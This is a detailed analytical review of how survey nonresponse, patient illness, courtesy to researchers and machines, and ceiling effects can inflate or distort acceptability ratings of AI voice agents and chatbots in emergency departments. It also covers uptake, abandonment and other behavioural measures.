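Suppose that 90% of the patients who answer a survey call a conversation acceptable. The share among everyone who was offered it also depends on the patients who didn't answer:

overall approval = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *m*

The survey overstates approval by (1 − *r*) × (*a* − *m*), where *r* is the share of patients who answered, *a* is the approval rate among them and *m* is the approval rate the missing patients would have given. If the two approval rates are the same, the error is zero no matter how many patients are missing.

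Pajka's study provides realistic values for *r*. For every 51 patients who had the interview, 49 refused. The middle column below assumes that all 51 answer a survey straight after the interview, and the last column assumes that only the 30 who responded at follow-up answer it.

| Assumed approval among the missing | Overall, if 51 of 100 answer | Overall, if 30 of 100 answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 97% |
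| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | 80% | 76% |
| 50% | 70% | 62% |
| 20% | 56% | 41% |
| 0% | 46% | 27% |

With 51 answers, the Wilson interval around 90% runs from about 79% to 96%, but it doesn't account for the patients who didn't answer. If none of them approved, the figure for all 100 patients would be 46%. It is much safer to claim that most of the 100 would approve, which holds unless fewer than about 8% of the refusers would. With only 30 answers and the same 90% approval, that claim fails if approval among the missing patients is below about 33%.

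Patients who refuse would probably have approved of the conversation less often than those who felt able to talk, though some would have approved. Someone who refuses because of exhaustion may have nothing against the conversation and might have welcomed it the next morning, so counting every refusal as disapproval would underestimate acceptability. However, burden is part of acceptability in Sekhon's framework, and a patient who feels too overwhelmed to start has already judged the burden too high.

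### Who returns an emergency department survey

Few emergency patients answer surveys, even when no chatbot is involved. In *Methods for Improving Response Rates in an Emergency Department Setting*, Mathews, Parast and colleagues (2019) tested an early version of ED CAHPS, the emergency department survey. They randomly assigned 4,017 patients from eight American hospitals to five methods of contact.

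| Method | Response rate |
|---|---|
| Email, then post, then telephone | 30.7% |
| Post, then telephone | 25.3% |
| Paper survey handed over at discharge | 9.6% |
| Email with a link | 4.3% |
| Letter with a web address | 0.8% |

The email methods could not reach most patients because only 30% had a working email address on file. The share was 31% among patients aged 18 to 24 and 18% among those aged 85 or over. Registration staff sometimes did not ask for an email address, especially when a patient needed immediate care.

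When staff handed out surveys in person, some patients never got one. Nurses forgot the packets when they were out of sight, and for a day one hospital missed the patients with minor problems who left from the lobby. Some staff admitted withholding surveys from patients who seemed distant or negative. Each hospital was to hand out all 100 of its packets, so a withheld packet could go to a friendlier patient. The response rate would look the same, but the ratings would probably be higher.

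The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports that two earlier field tests had response rates of about 20%, and that the rate in the larger test was 13.7% among patients surveyed only by post. AHRQ notes that hospitals have less accurate contact details for emergency patients than for admitted patients. The larger test covered 50 hospitals but used only an English questionnaire, according to *Approaches for enhancing patient-reported experience measurement with ethnically diverse communities*, so it could provide little information about patients who speak other languages.

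The patients who respond also differ from those who don't. Lee, Altamirano and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Age, Race and Emergency Department Treatment Area*, analysed 3,038 surveys from a Californian emergency department, where the response rate was 10%. People over 60 made up 51% of respondents but 25% of the patients sent home. White patients made up 63% of respondents and 32% of those sent home, while Hispanic patients made up 15% of respondents and 36% of those sent home.

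Both imbalances favour high ratings. The odds of giving doctors the top score for courtesy rose by about 10% with each decade of age, and 76% of White patients gave that score, compared with 65% of Hispanic patients. In *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Negative Patient Experiences in Emergency Department Care*, older patients also reported better experiences, and people who constantly struggled for money reported worse ones than people who never did. The slight overrepresentation of women in Lee's survey has the opposite effect, because women gave fewer top scores than men.

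In Lee's study, patients in the areas for the most serious emergencies and for minor problems were the most likely to give the top score for courtesy (78% and 76%, compared with 70% and 71% in the two areas in between). This may be because serious cases get more attention and minor ones a quicker visit. But the researchers did not know the response rate in each area, so the pattern could partly reflect who replied.

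A response rate also doesn't show how many patients surveyors removed from the denominator. CMS's *Emergency Department Patient Experience of Care Discharged to Community Survey Recommended Guidelines* (2020) has separate codes for patients who have died, face a language barrier, or cannot respond because of mental or physical incapacity, and counts all three as "ineligible", not as nonresponse. *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients*, a trial of hospital surveys, excluded 4.6% of its 36,001 sampled patients for these reasons. The share could be higher in a study of seriously ill emergency patients.

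ED CAHPS leaves out a larger group because it covers only patients who go home. Of the 48 patients in Pajka's study with a recorded destination, 38 (79%) stayed in the hospital, as inpatients or for observation. A hospital that relied on ED CAHPS to judge a tool like ED GOAL-AI would hear from few of the patients it is meant for.

### Delirium, pain and fear

In *Early Diagnosis of Delirium in Geriatric Patients in Emergency Departments*, Albusac-Olivares, Chami-Peña and colleagues (2026) combined 11 studies and estimated that 20.6% of older emergency patients have delirium. The results varied so much between studies that this average is a poor guide to the rate at any particular hospital, but even half the average would matter to a researcher asking older patients for their opinions.

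Staff miss many cases of delirium. *A Research Agenda for the Assessment and Management of Acute Behavioral Changes* cites studies in which they missed 57% to 83% of cases, and *Pharmacological Management of Delirium in Older Adults in the Emergency Department* puts the figure at around two-thirds. Patients with the agitated form soon attract attention, but those with the hypoactive form are slow, quiet and apathetic, which is easy to mistake for tiredness or depression. Researchers may also think these quiet patients would be easy to include in a study.

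In *Delirium screening in the emergency department* (Meged-Book, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024), two trained physicians tested 451 patients aged 65 or over at a large Israeli hospital and found delirium in 67 (14.9%). The department's own staff diagnosed it in 1.9% of 780 patients who came during the same shifts but were not tested. The two groups were similar in age, so staff probably missed most cases.

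However, staff sometimes notice confusion without diagnosing delirium. They had described confusion in 35 of the 67 patients with delirium, and in 12 of the 384 without it. If a chatbot study had excluded everyone whom staff described as confused, 404 patients would have remained, and 32 of them (8%) would have had delirium. In a study of 55 people, that is about four. Even if all four had called ED GOAL-AI "completely respectful" without understanding the question, removing them would lower the result only from 94.5% to 94.1%. Undetected delirium among respondents therefore affects the average less than the absence of everyone too ill to answer. It is a more serious problem for consent, since these patients may not have understood what they agreed to.

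In the Israeli study, the physicians tested only 37% of the older patients who arrived while they were on duty. Nobody recorded why the others went untested, though some refused and some could not communicate. If patients who could not communicate were more often delirious than those tested, the true rate of delirium was above 14.9%.

Patients with cognitive impairment may still have capacity. A person with mild dementia may be unable to recall three words but still know that they don't want to discuss death with a machine. Pajka and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a brief memory test. This made the interviews and follow-up more dependable, but it probably also excluded some patients who could have given a considered opinion.

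Pain and sedation can affect a patient's ratings by contributing to delirium. Albusac-Olivares and colleagues list severe pain among the factors that raise the risk, along with common painkillers and sedatives (opioids and benzodiazepines). Confusion may also make pain harder to report. In Meged-Book's study, 10% of patients with delirium rated their pain at 4 or more on a ten-point scale, compared with 25% of the others. The patients with delirium may have been in less pain, but some may not have been able to turn what they felt into a number, which patients must also do when they rate respectfulness on a five-point scale.

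Patients who are in pain or drowsy but not delirious may still answer carelessly. One might tick the top box just to finish the survey, and another might give a courteous voice agent a low rating because they felt miserable that afternoon. It is therefore hard to predict whether these errors raise or lower the ratings. Fear and exhaustion more clearly affect who takes part, since patients who felt overwhelmed often refused and clinicians kept the most distressed away from the researchers.

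### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to report how many patients were lost at each stage, starting with those whom clinicians ruled out, so that readers can do the arithmetic above. Staff would have to log a reason for each loss, which they may be too busy to do. The log also wouldn't show what the missing patients thought.

Weighting uses the respondents to stand in for people like them who didn't respond. Lee's figures allow a rough example. Overall, 73% of respondents gave the top score for courtesy. If each ethnic group counts according to its share of patients sent home, and the remaining 18% of patients would have answered like the respondents from smaller groups, the figure becomes:

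0.32 × 76% (White) + 0.36 × 65% (Hispanic) + 0.14 × 68% (Asian) + 0.18 × 70% (others) = 70%

Even a severe imbalance in ethnicity therefore changes the result by only three percentage points. This is reassuring only if the Hispanic patients who replied resemble those who didn't, which can't be checked by weighting. Similarly, rested 75-year-olds poorly represent exhausted ones, though hospital records list the same age for both. Weighting can't help with a group that has no respondents, such as people who don't speak English in a study that requires it.

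Relatives can answer for some patients, as CMS allows in ED CAHPS. The survey records whether someone answered for the patient or helped in another way, and whether that person was in the emergency department. CMS recommends adjusting hospitals' scores for this help, along with the patient's age, education, health, language and other characteristics. A daughter who sat beside the bed can report that a voice agent repeated its questions, but she can only guess whether her father felt respected. If she arrived after the conversation, she can't reliably report on either.

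*Refinement of an Emergency Department-Based, Advance Care Planning Intervention* (Ouchi, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 31% of older emergency patients have dementia. The team adapted its human-led conversation for patients with cognitive impairment and their caregivers. It also planned to enrol caregivers in a later trial, according to the protocol, *Emergency department-based, nurse-initiated, serious illness conversation intervention for older adults*. Yet *Exploring Patients' Perceptions of an Advance Care Planning Intervention* (Shiozawa, Morton and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 52 of the 70 participants who had the conversation, and only two of the 52 answered on a patient's behalf.

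A short or spoken survey might suit a patient who can't manage a long form. In *Comparing SF-36 Scores Collected Through Web-Based Questionnaire Self-completions and Telephone Interviews*, 75% of patients responded by telephone and 29% online. But in a South Korean trial, *Mode Effects Between Mobile Web and Telephone Surveys on Patient Experience Scores*, the response rate was higher by mobile web (32.5%) than by telephone (22.4%). The best method evidently depends on the country and the patients. A higher response rate also doesn't guarantee a less biased result. *Real-time Patient Experience Surveys Lead to Better Scores* found that emergency patients surveyed in person were more likely to respond than those surveyed by post, but also rated their doctors more favourably, perhaps partly out of courtesy.

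Shiozawa and colleagues interviewed only people who had taken part, so their mostly positive findings can't explain why others declined. Researchers could ask each patient who refuses a single question, such as whether they would have had the same conversation with a nurse that day. A patient who says yes may object to the AI, while one who says no is more likely to be exhausted or unwilling to discuss the subject with anyone. Some patients will decline to answer this too, and researchers shouldn't press a frightened person for an answer.

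### The question that willing patients can answer

Ratings from volunteers show how many patients find the conversation acceptable among those who are well enough to approach, speak the language, agree to take part and complete the survey. A defender of these studies can fairly argue that nobody intended to measure the opinion of every emergency patient. *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*, for example, limits its conclusion to "clinically stable" older adults with advanced illnesses.

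This may be the right question for a hospital that plans to offer a voice agent as an option. If 51 of 100 suitable patients accept and 90% of them approve, about 46 will be content and 49 will have refused. Those refusals do little harm if a nurse or doctor is available when the patients feel ready. Acceptance may also be higher in ordinary use than in a study, because some patients who refuse research would be happy to talk to the agent without a consent form or follow-up call.

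Ratings from patients who agreed to join the study are not enough if the hospital makes a chatbot the standard way to check in. Tired and overwhelmed patients would then have to use it or find the strength to ask for a person, and patients who don't speak the chatbot's language may be unable to do either. Nearly half of the chatbot's users could be people who would have refused to join the study, and the study's 90% rating would not include their views.

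## How the moment of asking shapes the answers

Patients who complete a survey may still give kinder answers than they would give a friend that evening. One possible reason is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that will please the asker or reflect well on oneself. A patient in hospital may want to please the researcher who built the chatbot or the nurse who brings their painkillers, and may even want to be polite to the chatbot. Habits that have little to do with kindness, such as agreeing with any statement on a form, can also distort answers.

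### Courtesy to the maker

People who know that a researcher made a product may praise it to avoid disappointing her, or because they expect her new version to be better. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!”*, measured this with 450 male university students and rickshaw drivers in Bangalore, India. In the first experiment, an interviewer showed each of 200 men the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. She said that one phone used her new video player, then asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same. The video on her phone was preferred by 103 men and the other by 41, while only 56 said that they looked the same.

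The bias was largest when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator. In that group, 35 drivers preferred her phone and seven preferred the other one. With a local interviewer, the split was 19 to nine. Chance could explain this difference between the interviewers (*p* = 0.13), but the difference appeared again in a second experiment (*p* = 0.049).

For the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. Each row below shows 50 rickshaw drivers.

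| What the interviewer said | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either player being hers | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| The worse video used her player (local interviewer) | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| The worse video used her player (foreign interviewer with translator) | 27 | 19 | 4 |

The split of 27 to 19 isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.24), so the experiment doesn't establish that most drivers would choose the worse video for a foreign visitor. But a few words from her raised the share who chose it from 8% to 54%. Even among the students, who had more experience with technology, the share rose from 2% to 20%.

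Asking people to explain their answers would not have exposed the bias. One student who had watched two identical videos said the interviewer's player had a better frame rate. Dell and colleagues concluded from such comments that many participants believed what they said.

In an emergency department, this bias would raise a chatbot's ratings if the person who hands out the survey also introduces the chatbot as the team's own. The size of the effect could be quite different from that in Bangalore, where the participants were all men and none was ill. Both interviewers there were women, and the translator may have mattered as much as the interviewer's status.

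The obvious remedy is for somebody unconnected with the project to hand out the survey without saying who made the chatbot. This takes an extra member of staff, and patients may still guess who made it. Dell and colleagues also recommend asking for facts instead of opinions where possible. For example, a patient can report whether a voice agent asked the same question twice, and a researcher can check the answer against the transcript. But whether the agent was respectful is a matter of opinion, so factual questions can't replace a rating of respectfulness.

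### Courtesy to the machine

Most people soften their criticism when the person they are criticising asks for it. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people do the same for a computer. They ran two studies with 30 participants each, one using text and the other a voice. Participants completed a task with a computer, then rated that computer on the same machine, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine gave more favourable and less varied ratings.

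Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text study. (CASA, "computers are social actors", is the theory that people automatically treat computers like people.) A computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated it on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", either on the same computer or on a different one. In the original study, with about ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. Among Heyselaar's 132 participants, it was 5.7 on both.

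The new result is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original one of about 1.6 standard deviations. A small effect is still possible, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.3 standard deviations. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) adapted the idea to robots in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?* and also didn't find the expected politeness.

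Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Alternatively, participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and so been polite on both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still treat language models socially, because the models are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. This is plausible for a voice agent that says it is sorry the patient is in pain, but neither the desktop study nor the robot study tested a language model.

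Patients' politeness would raise the ratings of an agent that asks patients to rate it, though probably not by much. HarborBot asked for its own ratings, yet only 29% of its patients chose the top answer for acceptability. There was no comparison group that answered outside the chat, so it is unknown whether the figure would have been lower there.

Moving the questions to a separate form is a simple precaution, but it makes rating harder for patients who can't hold a pen or read small print, some of whom could have answered the agent aloud. A hospital could test whether the precaution is necessary by randomly assigning patients to rate the agent in the conversation or on the form.

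### Staff in the room

Patients who are still in the department depend on its staff. Even when promised confidentiality, they may worry that a complaint will reach their nurse while they still need care. In *Real-time Patient Experience Surveys Lead to Better Scores*, emergency patients rated their doctors higher in person than by post. Dell and colleagues cite similar experience from Indonesia, where health centre patients withheld criticism from the government workers collecting satisfaction data.

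Neither finding isolates the effect of the setting, because patients who answer in person may differ from those who answer by post. A better experiment would first recruit patients willing to answer in either place, then randomly assign them to answer at the bedside or at home. Even then, patients at home would have had more time to forget the conversation or to learn how their illness turned out.

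Staff can also change the experience that patients are rating. Currie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model-powered system for semi-structured interview in health research*, tested an AI interviewer with caregivers of children with asthma in subsidised housing in Washington, DC. The AI asked about their asthma care needs and their experiences with Healthy Home programmes, which address asthma triggers in housing. One researcher sat with each caregiver to give technical help while another observed and took notes. The caregivers then evaluated the AI in person, and the researchers recorded what they said.

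Of the 29 caregivers, 27 (93.1%) reported feeling comfortable. (The abstract says 28 caregivers, but the results use 29.) They attributed their comfort partly to the AI's tone and partly to the researchers. One said the interview felt natural, but added that "someone was there if I got stuck". The 93.1% therefore measures comfort with an AI when a human helper is present, and doesn't predict how comfortable the same caregivers would be alone at home if the screen froze.

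The researchers' presence could have raised the figure in two ways. Their help may have made the interview more comfortable, which would be a real benefit, and their presence during the evaluation may have made caregivers less willing to complain. A study with four groups could separate these effects:

| | Helper absent during the survey | Helper present during the survey |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper absent during the conversation** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
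| **Helper present during the conversation** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If help improves the conversation, group 3 should give higher ratings than group 1. If the helper's presence discourages criticism, group 4 should give higher ratings than group 3. However, each group contains only a quarter of the patients, and someone must still be close enough to step in if a patient becomes distressed.

Currie and colleagues acknowledge the risk of social desirability bias and recommend anonymous or independent evaluations. Even so, some caregivers gave unfavorable answers. Of the 29 caregivers, 13 (44.8%) preferred a human interviewer, 10 appreciated both, and only 5 preferred the AI. One complained that the AI repeated itself as though "it wasn't hearing what it wanted to hear".

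Most emergency studies have some staff nearby, and research staff stayed at the bedside throughout the ED GOAL-AI conversations. Their presence probably makes ratings higher than they would be for an unattended agent. Patients would be freer to criticise in an anonymous survey after discharge, but many would never return it. A simpler compromise is for staff to leave the bedside while the patient answers and to collect the form in a sealed envelope. This protects the patient's privacy, though it may not reassure someone who still needs treatment.

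### Agreement with statements

Some people tend to agree with any statement they read, because agreeing takes less effort than considering the statement or seems more polite. All four statements in the AIM are favourable, so a patient who does this will appear to welcome the chatbot.

Including an unfavourable statement in a survey can help show whether respondents simply agree with everything. In *User Experiences of a Chatbot for Supporting the Self-Management*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot with South Korean cancer patients and their caregivers. The patients needed a catheter for chemotherapy, a thin tube that runs from a vein in the arm to a large vein near the heart. The 2022 study used a chatbot with prepared answers, so it provides little evidence about the abilities of today's language models, but its survey is still informative. Nineteen of its 20 statements were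 favourable, and the other was that the chatbot was challenging to use. At most one of the 23 respondents agreed with the unfavourable statement, so they evidently weren't agreeing with everything.

This check is not an experiment, and one statement can't rule out a milder tendency to agree. To measure the bias, researchers could randomly assign patients to rate either "The chatbot was easy to use" or "The chatbot was difficult to use". If 90% agreed with the first statement but only 75% disagreed with the second, the wording would account for the 15-point difference in apparent approval.

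Tired emergency patients may be especially prone to agreeing with statements, which would raise scores on favourable ones. Wording half the items negatively would reduce the effect on the total score, but a drowsy patient can easily misread a negative statement and give the opposite of their intended answer. Asking "How respectful was the chatbot?", with answers from "not at all respectful" to "completely respectful", is often simpler. The patient then has no statement to agree with, but must read a new set of answers for each question.

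### Relief, gratitude and memory

If a patient rates a chatbot just after learning that their chest pain isn't a heart attack, their relief may raise the rating. Gratitude to a nurse who brought a blanket or a doctor who took time to explain a scan can have the same effect.

Relief should count towards a chatbot's rating when the chatbot caused it. One of Jo's participants, a patient in her seventies, said that she relied on the catheter chatbot and felt much less anxious because of it. Relief about a normal heart tracing should not count. An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning patients to rate the chatbot before or after they receive their test results. The results would still have to arrive on time, because delaying good news for a survey would be unkind and delaying bad news could be dangerous.

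People tend to judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. Patients can remember a colonoscopy as less unpleasant if it ends with a few milder minutes, even though those minutes make the examination longer.

Suppose a patient talks with a voice agent for five minutes and would rate the successive minutes 4, 4, 1, 4 and 5 out of 5, an average of 3.6. In the third minute the agent asks a clumsy question about dying, and in the last it thanks her warmly. In a simple version of the peak-end rule, her remembered rating is the average of the worst minute and the last, which is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. If the clumsy question comes last and the scores are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 1, the average is still 3.6 but the remembered rating falls to 1.

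Because of the peak-end rule, patients in an emergency department may rate a conversation better than it was overall if it ended with thanks, or worse if a technical fault ended it after four good minutes. Asking about particular moments, such as whether any question was upsetting, would give a fuller picture, but it would lengthen the survey and ask patients to return to a subject they may have found painful.

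When people use a chatbot repeatedly, their ratings can depend on how long they have been using it. Heyselaar describes an earlier study in which participants talked to a chatbot over three weeks. They were enthusiastic at first, but their ratings of its likability, believability and intimacy fell with each interaction. Patients who get a chatbot call every morning about their blood pressure should therefore rate the chatbot after the novelty has worn off. A first impression is more appropriate for a single conversation in an emergency department.

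### Ceiling effects

Courtesy, agreement and gratitude can all push answers towards the top of a scale. When enough answers gather there, the scale can't separate good from better, which is called a ceiling effect. This can also happen without bias if most patients had an excellent experience.

Presson, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Psychometric properties of the Press Ganey Outpatient Medical Practice Survey*, analysed 34,503 surveys from a university health system in Utah. Patients rated their visit on 24 items, from "very poor" to "very good". The share who chose "very good" ranged from 55.4% for waiting time to 84.1% for the clinician's friendliness, and was 83.3% for how understandable the clinician's explanations were. Patients received the survey by email after their visit, so these high scores did not depend on a researcher being present. However, only about 12.6% of patients responded,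 and those who didn't may have been less satisfied.

A total score based on all 24 items has more room for differences, but 29.3% of patients still gave a perfect 100, so small differences have a large effect on rankings. If a patient marks one of the ten items about the clinician "good" and everything else "very good", the total is only about 0.4 points below 100, but it ranks below every perfect score. By one method of ranking in Presson and colleagues' data, a score of 100 is at the 100th percentile and a score of 99.5 is at the 70.7th. Anyone who saw only the percentiles might mistake this small difference for a serious problem.

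Ratings of the catheter chatbot seem to have reached an even higher ceiling, since Jo and colleagues report that all 23 survey respondents would recommend it. They say they counted only "agree" and "strongly agree" as positive, but their averages don't fit this description. For ease of finding information, they report 23 positive answers with an average of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 4. If every answer were 3 ("agree") or 4 ("strongly agree"), the average could be 3.00 only if everyone chose 3, and the standard deviation would then be 0.

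The researchers probably also counted neutral answers as positive. If so, the average of 3.39 and standard deviation of 0.72 for recommending the chatbot correspond to 12 people who strongly agreed, eight who agreed and three who were neutral. The top-box score would then be 52%, and 87% would have given a favourable answer. That is still a good result, but the perfect score would be partly due to how the researchers grouped the answers. Only 28 of the 56 people in the study had used the chatbot, and 23 of those 28 responded.

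### How a ceiling hides a difference

Suppose 100 patients use voice agent A and another 100 use voice agent B. Each patient privately rates the agent's respectfulness from 1 to 10, but the form offers only five answers. Anyone with a private score of 8 or more ticks 5, and anyone with a 6 ticks 4.

| Private score | Patients using A | Patients using B | Answer on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 15 | 5 |
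| 9 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 50 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

The average private score is 9.05 for A and 8.35 for B. This gap of 0.7, or about 0.6 standard deviations, is large enough to matter to a hospital. Yet on the form, both agents have a mean of 4.9 and a top-box score of 90%. Recruiting 10,000 patients would not reveal the difference, because their answers on the form do not record it.

A ceiling usually hides only part of a difference, but researchers need more patients to detect what remains. Suppose private opinions follow a bell curve, 90% of agent A's patients choose the top answer, and agent B's patients are 0.3 standard deviations less happy on average. About 84% of B's patients will then choose the top answer. A study comparing these percentages needs around 450 patients per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the top answer required a higher opinion, so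 that only half of A's patients chose it, about 275 per agent would be enough.

A ceiling also makes improvement hard to demonstrate. In the ED GOAL-AI study, 52 of the 55 patients rated the agent "completely respectful". Even if another 55 patients all gave a new version that rating, the difference would not be statistically significant (*p* = 0.24, Fisher's exact test).

### Wider scales and different questions

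Adding answer options may lower the share of patients who give the top score, but many still do. *Validation of the PREM-MSZ resulting in the PREM-Q8* (ter Stege, Luong and colleagues, 2026) tested a Dutch questionnaire that uses a ten-point scale. It was sent to patients three months after treatment at outpatient clinics, and 31,120 completed it. On each of the six scored items, between 47.0% and 55.5% gave a 10. For understanding the clinician's explanation, the share was 53.1%, compared with 83.3% giving the top score on the similar item on the five-point Press Ganey scale. The extra options may explain part of this difference, but the patients, countries and timing also differed.

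The questionnaire was better at identifying unhappy patients. Among those who gave 6 or less when asked whether they would recommend the clinic, only 9.7% to 13.6% gave a 10, depending on which of the six items they were rating. This is a weak test, since people who wouldn't recommend a clinic will usually rate other aspects of it lower too. Still, the result suggests that a hospital could use such a scale to find a chatbot that many patients dislike, but not to choose between two that most patients like.

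Extra options help only if patients can tell them apart. In interviews about the questionnaire, patients had trouble distinguishing 8, 9 and 10. The researchers then showed later interviewees an unbalanced scale, which had more favourable options than unfavourable ones, with 6 meaning "yes" and 10 meaning "strongly agree". Most preferred the ordinary scale and found the unbalanced one less intuitive. Only eight people were interviewed, all of them women, and the first three did not see the unbalanced scale.

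Their preference doesn't show that the ordinary scale measures experience better, though confusion is a serious problem for a patient in pain. An unbalanced scale also makes criticism harder to express. If the options are "poor", "good", "very good", "excellent" and "perfect", a patient who thought the chatbot was mediocre has no suitable answer. ter Stege and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reduce ceiling effects by changing the scale had only limited success. Some of their interviewees said that their care couldn't have been better, and no scale can detect a difference that patients did not experience.

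Comparative questions avoid the ceiling by making patients choose. Of the caregivers who talked to the AI interviewer, 93.1% were comfortable with it but only 17.2% preferred it to a person, a reservation that the comfort rating had missed. A patient who would give both voice agents 5 out of 5 can still say which one they preferred. But patients need experience of both alternatives to compare them. Discussing dying with two agents in one afternoon would be a heavy burden for a seriously ill patient, and the first conversation would affect the second. Comparisons also don't stop people from answering out of courtesy. When Dell's participants compared two phones, they favoured the interviewer's.

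Another option is to ask every patient, "What is one thing we should change about the chatbot?" This wording assumes there is a fault, so naming one seems less rude. The catheter study gives some reason to expect useful answers. People who had used its chatbot knew that their interviewers belonged to the research team, but they still said that some answers didn't match their questions and that they couldn't find the chat again after closing it. Ter Stege and colleagues likewise added two open questions to their six scored items, one asking for improvements and the other for compliments.

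Somebody has to read and sort the answers, and patients may invent a fault to be helpful. Dell's students described differences in quality between identical videos, so a detailed complaint isn't necessarily real. A team can check some complaints against the transcript and give more weight to those that several patients make independently. For example, if six of 55 patients say a voice agent interrupted them, the team has something to fix even if all six rated it "completely respectful".

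### Biases that lower ratings

Reis and colleagues found that people rate the same advice lower when they believe an AI wrote it. An emergency patient may therefore rate a voice agent lower because it is a machine, but may also rate it higher to please the person who brought it. These effects could cancel out, but researchers have measured them in different people and on different tasks, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable correction.

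Comparisons with doctors are especially uncertain. The patients who felt slightly more heard by their doctors than by ED GOAL-AI were probably still in those doctors' care. They had more reason to avoid offending a doctor than a program on a tablet, so courtesy may have raised the doctors' scores more than the agent's. The average scores would then understate how well the agent did compared with the doctors. They would overstate it if patients instead felt more obliged to the researchers who had brought the agent.

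People may also speak more frankly to a machine because they don't expect it to judge them. *It's only a computer* (2014) argued that patients in clinical interviews would be less afraid to disclose personal matters to a virtual human, an animated character on a screen. Other experiments have found that people try harder to make a good impression when they believe their interviewer is human. One of Currie's caregivers said she could speak without worrying that someone would think she "wasn't doing enough", although two researchers were in the room.

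A patient who is frank with a voice agent about himself may not be frank about the agent. He may tell it how much he drinks, which he had hidden from his doctor, and then give it a high rating because the researcher beside him seems to want one. His disclosure would still make his medical history more accurate. A hospital could also use his frankness with machines to get a more honest rating, by asking him about the agent in a separate automated survey with no staff present.

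## Evidence from behaviour, transcripts and later records

Researchers can also evaluate a chatbot without asking patients to rate it, by counting how many patients used it, reading what it told them, or checking months later what clinicians wrote in the medical record. These methods avoid most of the biases of a bedside survey, but patients' behaviour can be as hard to interpret as their favourable ratings.

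### Uptake and abandonment

Chen, Li and colleagues measured chatbot uptake at a public hospital in Sichuan, China (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026). The hospital randomly selected half of the patients who booked online with participating physicians and sent them a link to a chatbot that would discuss their symptoms. Patients used it before 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1%). Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it.

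The other 83% did not necessarily find the chatbot unacceptable. Some may have missed the message, and 44% of the hospital's patients were farmers, many of whom had probably never used a chatbot. Uptake also depends on how patients are invited. When staff in Seattle approached emergency patients in person about HarborBot, 49% agreed to try it, perhaps because a staff member offering a tablet is harder to ignore than a link.

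Abandonment is the share of patients who start and then leave, and it depends heavily on when counting starts. *Engagement with a Chatbot-based Intervention* describes a chatbot that let patients order a COVID-19 test by post, and 170 patients completed an order.

| Starting point | Patients | Share who completed an order |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned them to the chatbot | 1,051 | 16% |
| They opened it | 309 | 55% |
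| They went past the introduction | 196 | 87% |

The 87% and 16% figures are both correct, but they could be used to support opposite views of the chat. Time spent in the chat is no clearer as a sign of success. Patients who started an order typically spent 70 seconds there, while the ten who looked around without starting one spent 113 seconds.

*Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities in Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Bhimani, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports results from routine use of Ana, WellSpan's voice agent. Its authors were from WellSpan and Hippocratic AI, the company that makes Ana. The study analysed calls to 1,878 patients who were due for bowel cancer screening. Ana reached 69.6% of the Spanish speakers and 53.0% of the English speakers. Among all patients on the list, 18.2% of Spanish speakers and 7.1% of English speakers agreed to receive a test kit, or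 about 26% and 13% of those Ana reached.

These patients had no active account on WellSpan's website, so email probably wouldn't have reached them. But the study had no comparison group called by a person, and Bhimani and colleagues don't know how many patients used the kit, which matters because someone may agree to a kit just to end the call.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *WellSpan Health, Hippocratic AI ink 'multi-year' partnership*, executives say that Ana now handles more than 160,000 calls a month, or over 7,000 hours of conversation. That is an average of about 2.6 minutes per call. The figures show that WellSpan relies on Ana, but they don't show whether patients prefer Ana to a nurse, because patients who answer the phone haven't chosen between them.

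Repeated contacts give patients more chances to stop taking part. In *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a trial for people with an irregular heartbeat, patients completed 75.6% of the first contacts and 47.4% of the seventh. Boredom may explain only part of this drop, because the researchers replaced many of the later calls with surveys. Patients rated 88.4% of the contacts they completed as useful, which is about 54% of all 550 contacts, including those they skipped or abandoned.

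### Completion with a researcher beside the bed

Most patients in ED GOAL-AI finished the conversation, and only one asked to stop. This is good evidence that a five-minute conversation is feasible with help, but weak evidence that patients found it acceptable. Patients couldn't get up and leave, and to stop they had to tell the researcher at their bedside. At home, they could have hung up without offending anyone.

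People in studies may also carry on because they want to please the researchers or help others, as *Beyond the Trial* points out. *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement* estimates how much study conditions affect the use of online mental health programmes. In studies that recruited participants and assessed them before and after, use was typically 4.06 times as high as among the general public. In three reports on people who had found a programme on their own, use was 0.84 to 1.27 times as high as among the general public, so the method of measuring use probably doesn't explain the gap.

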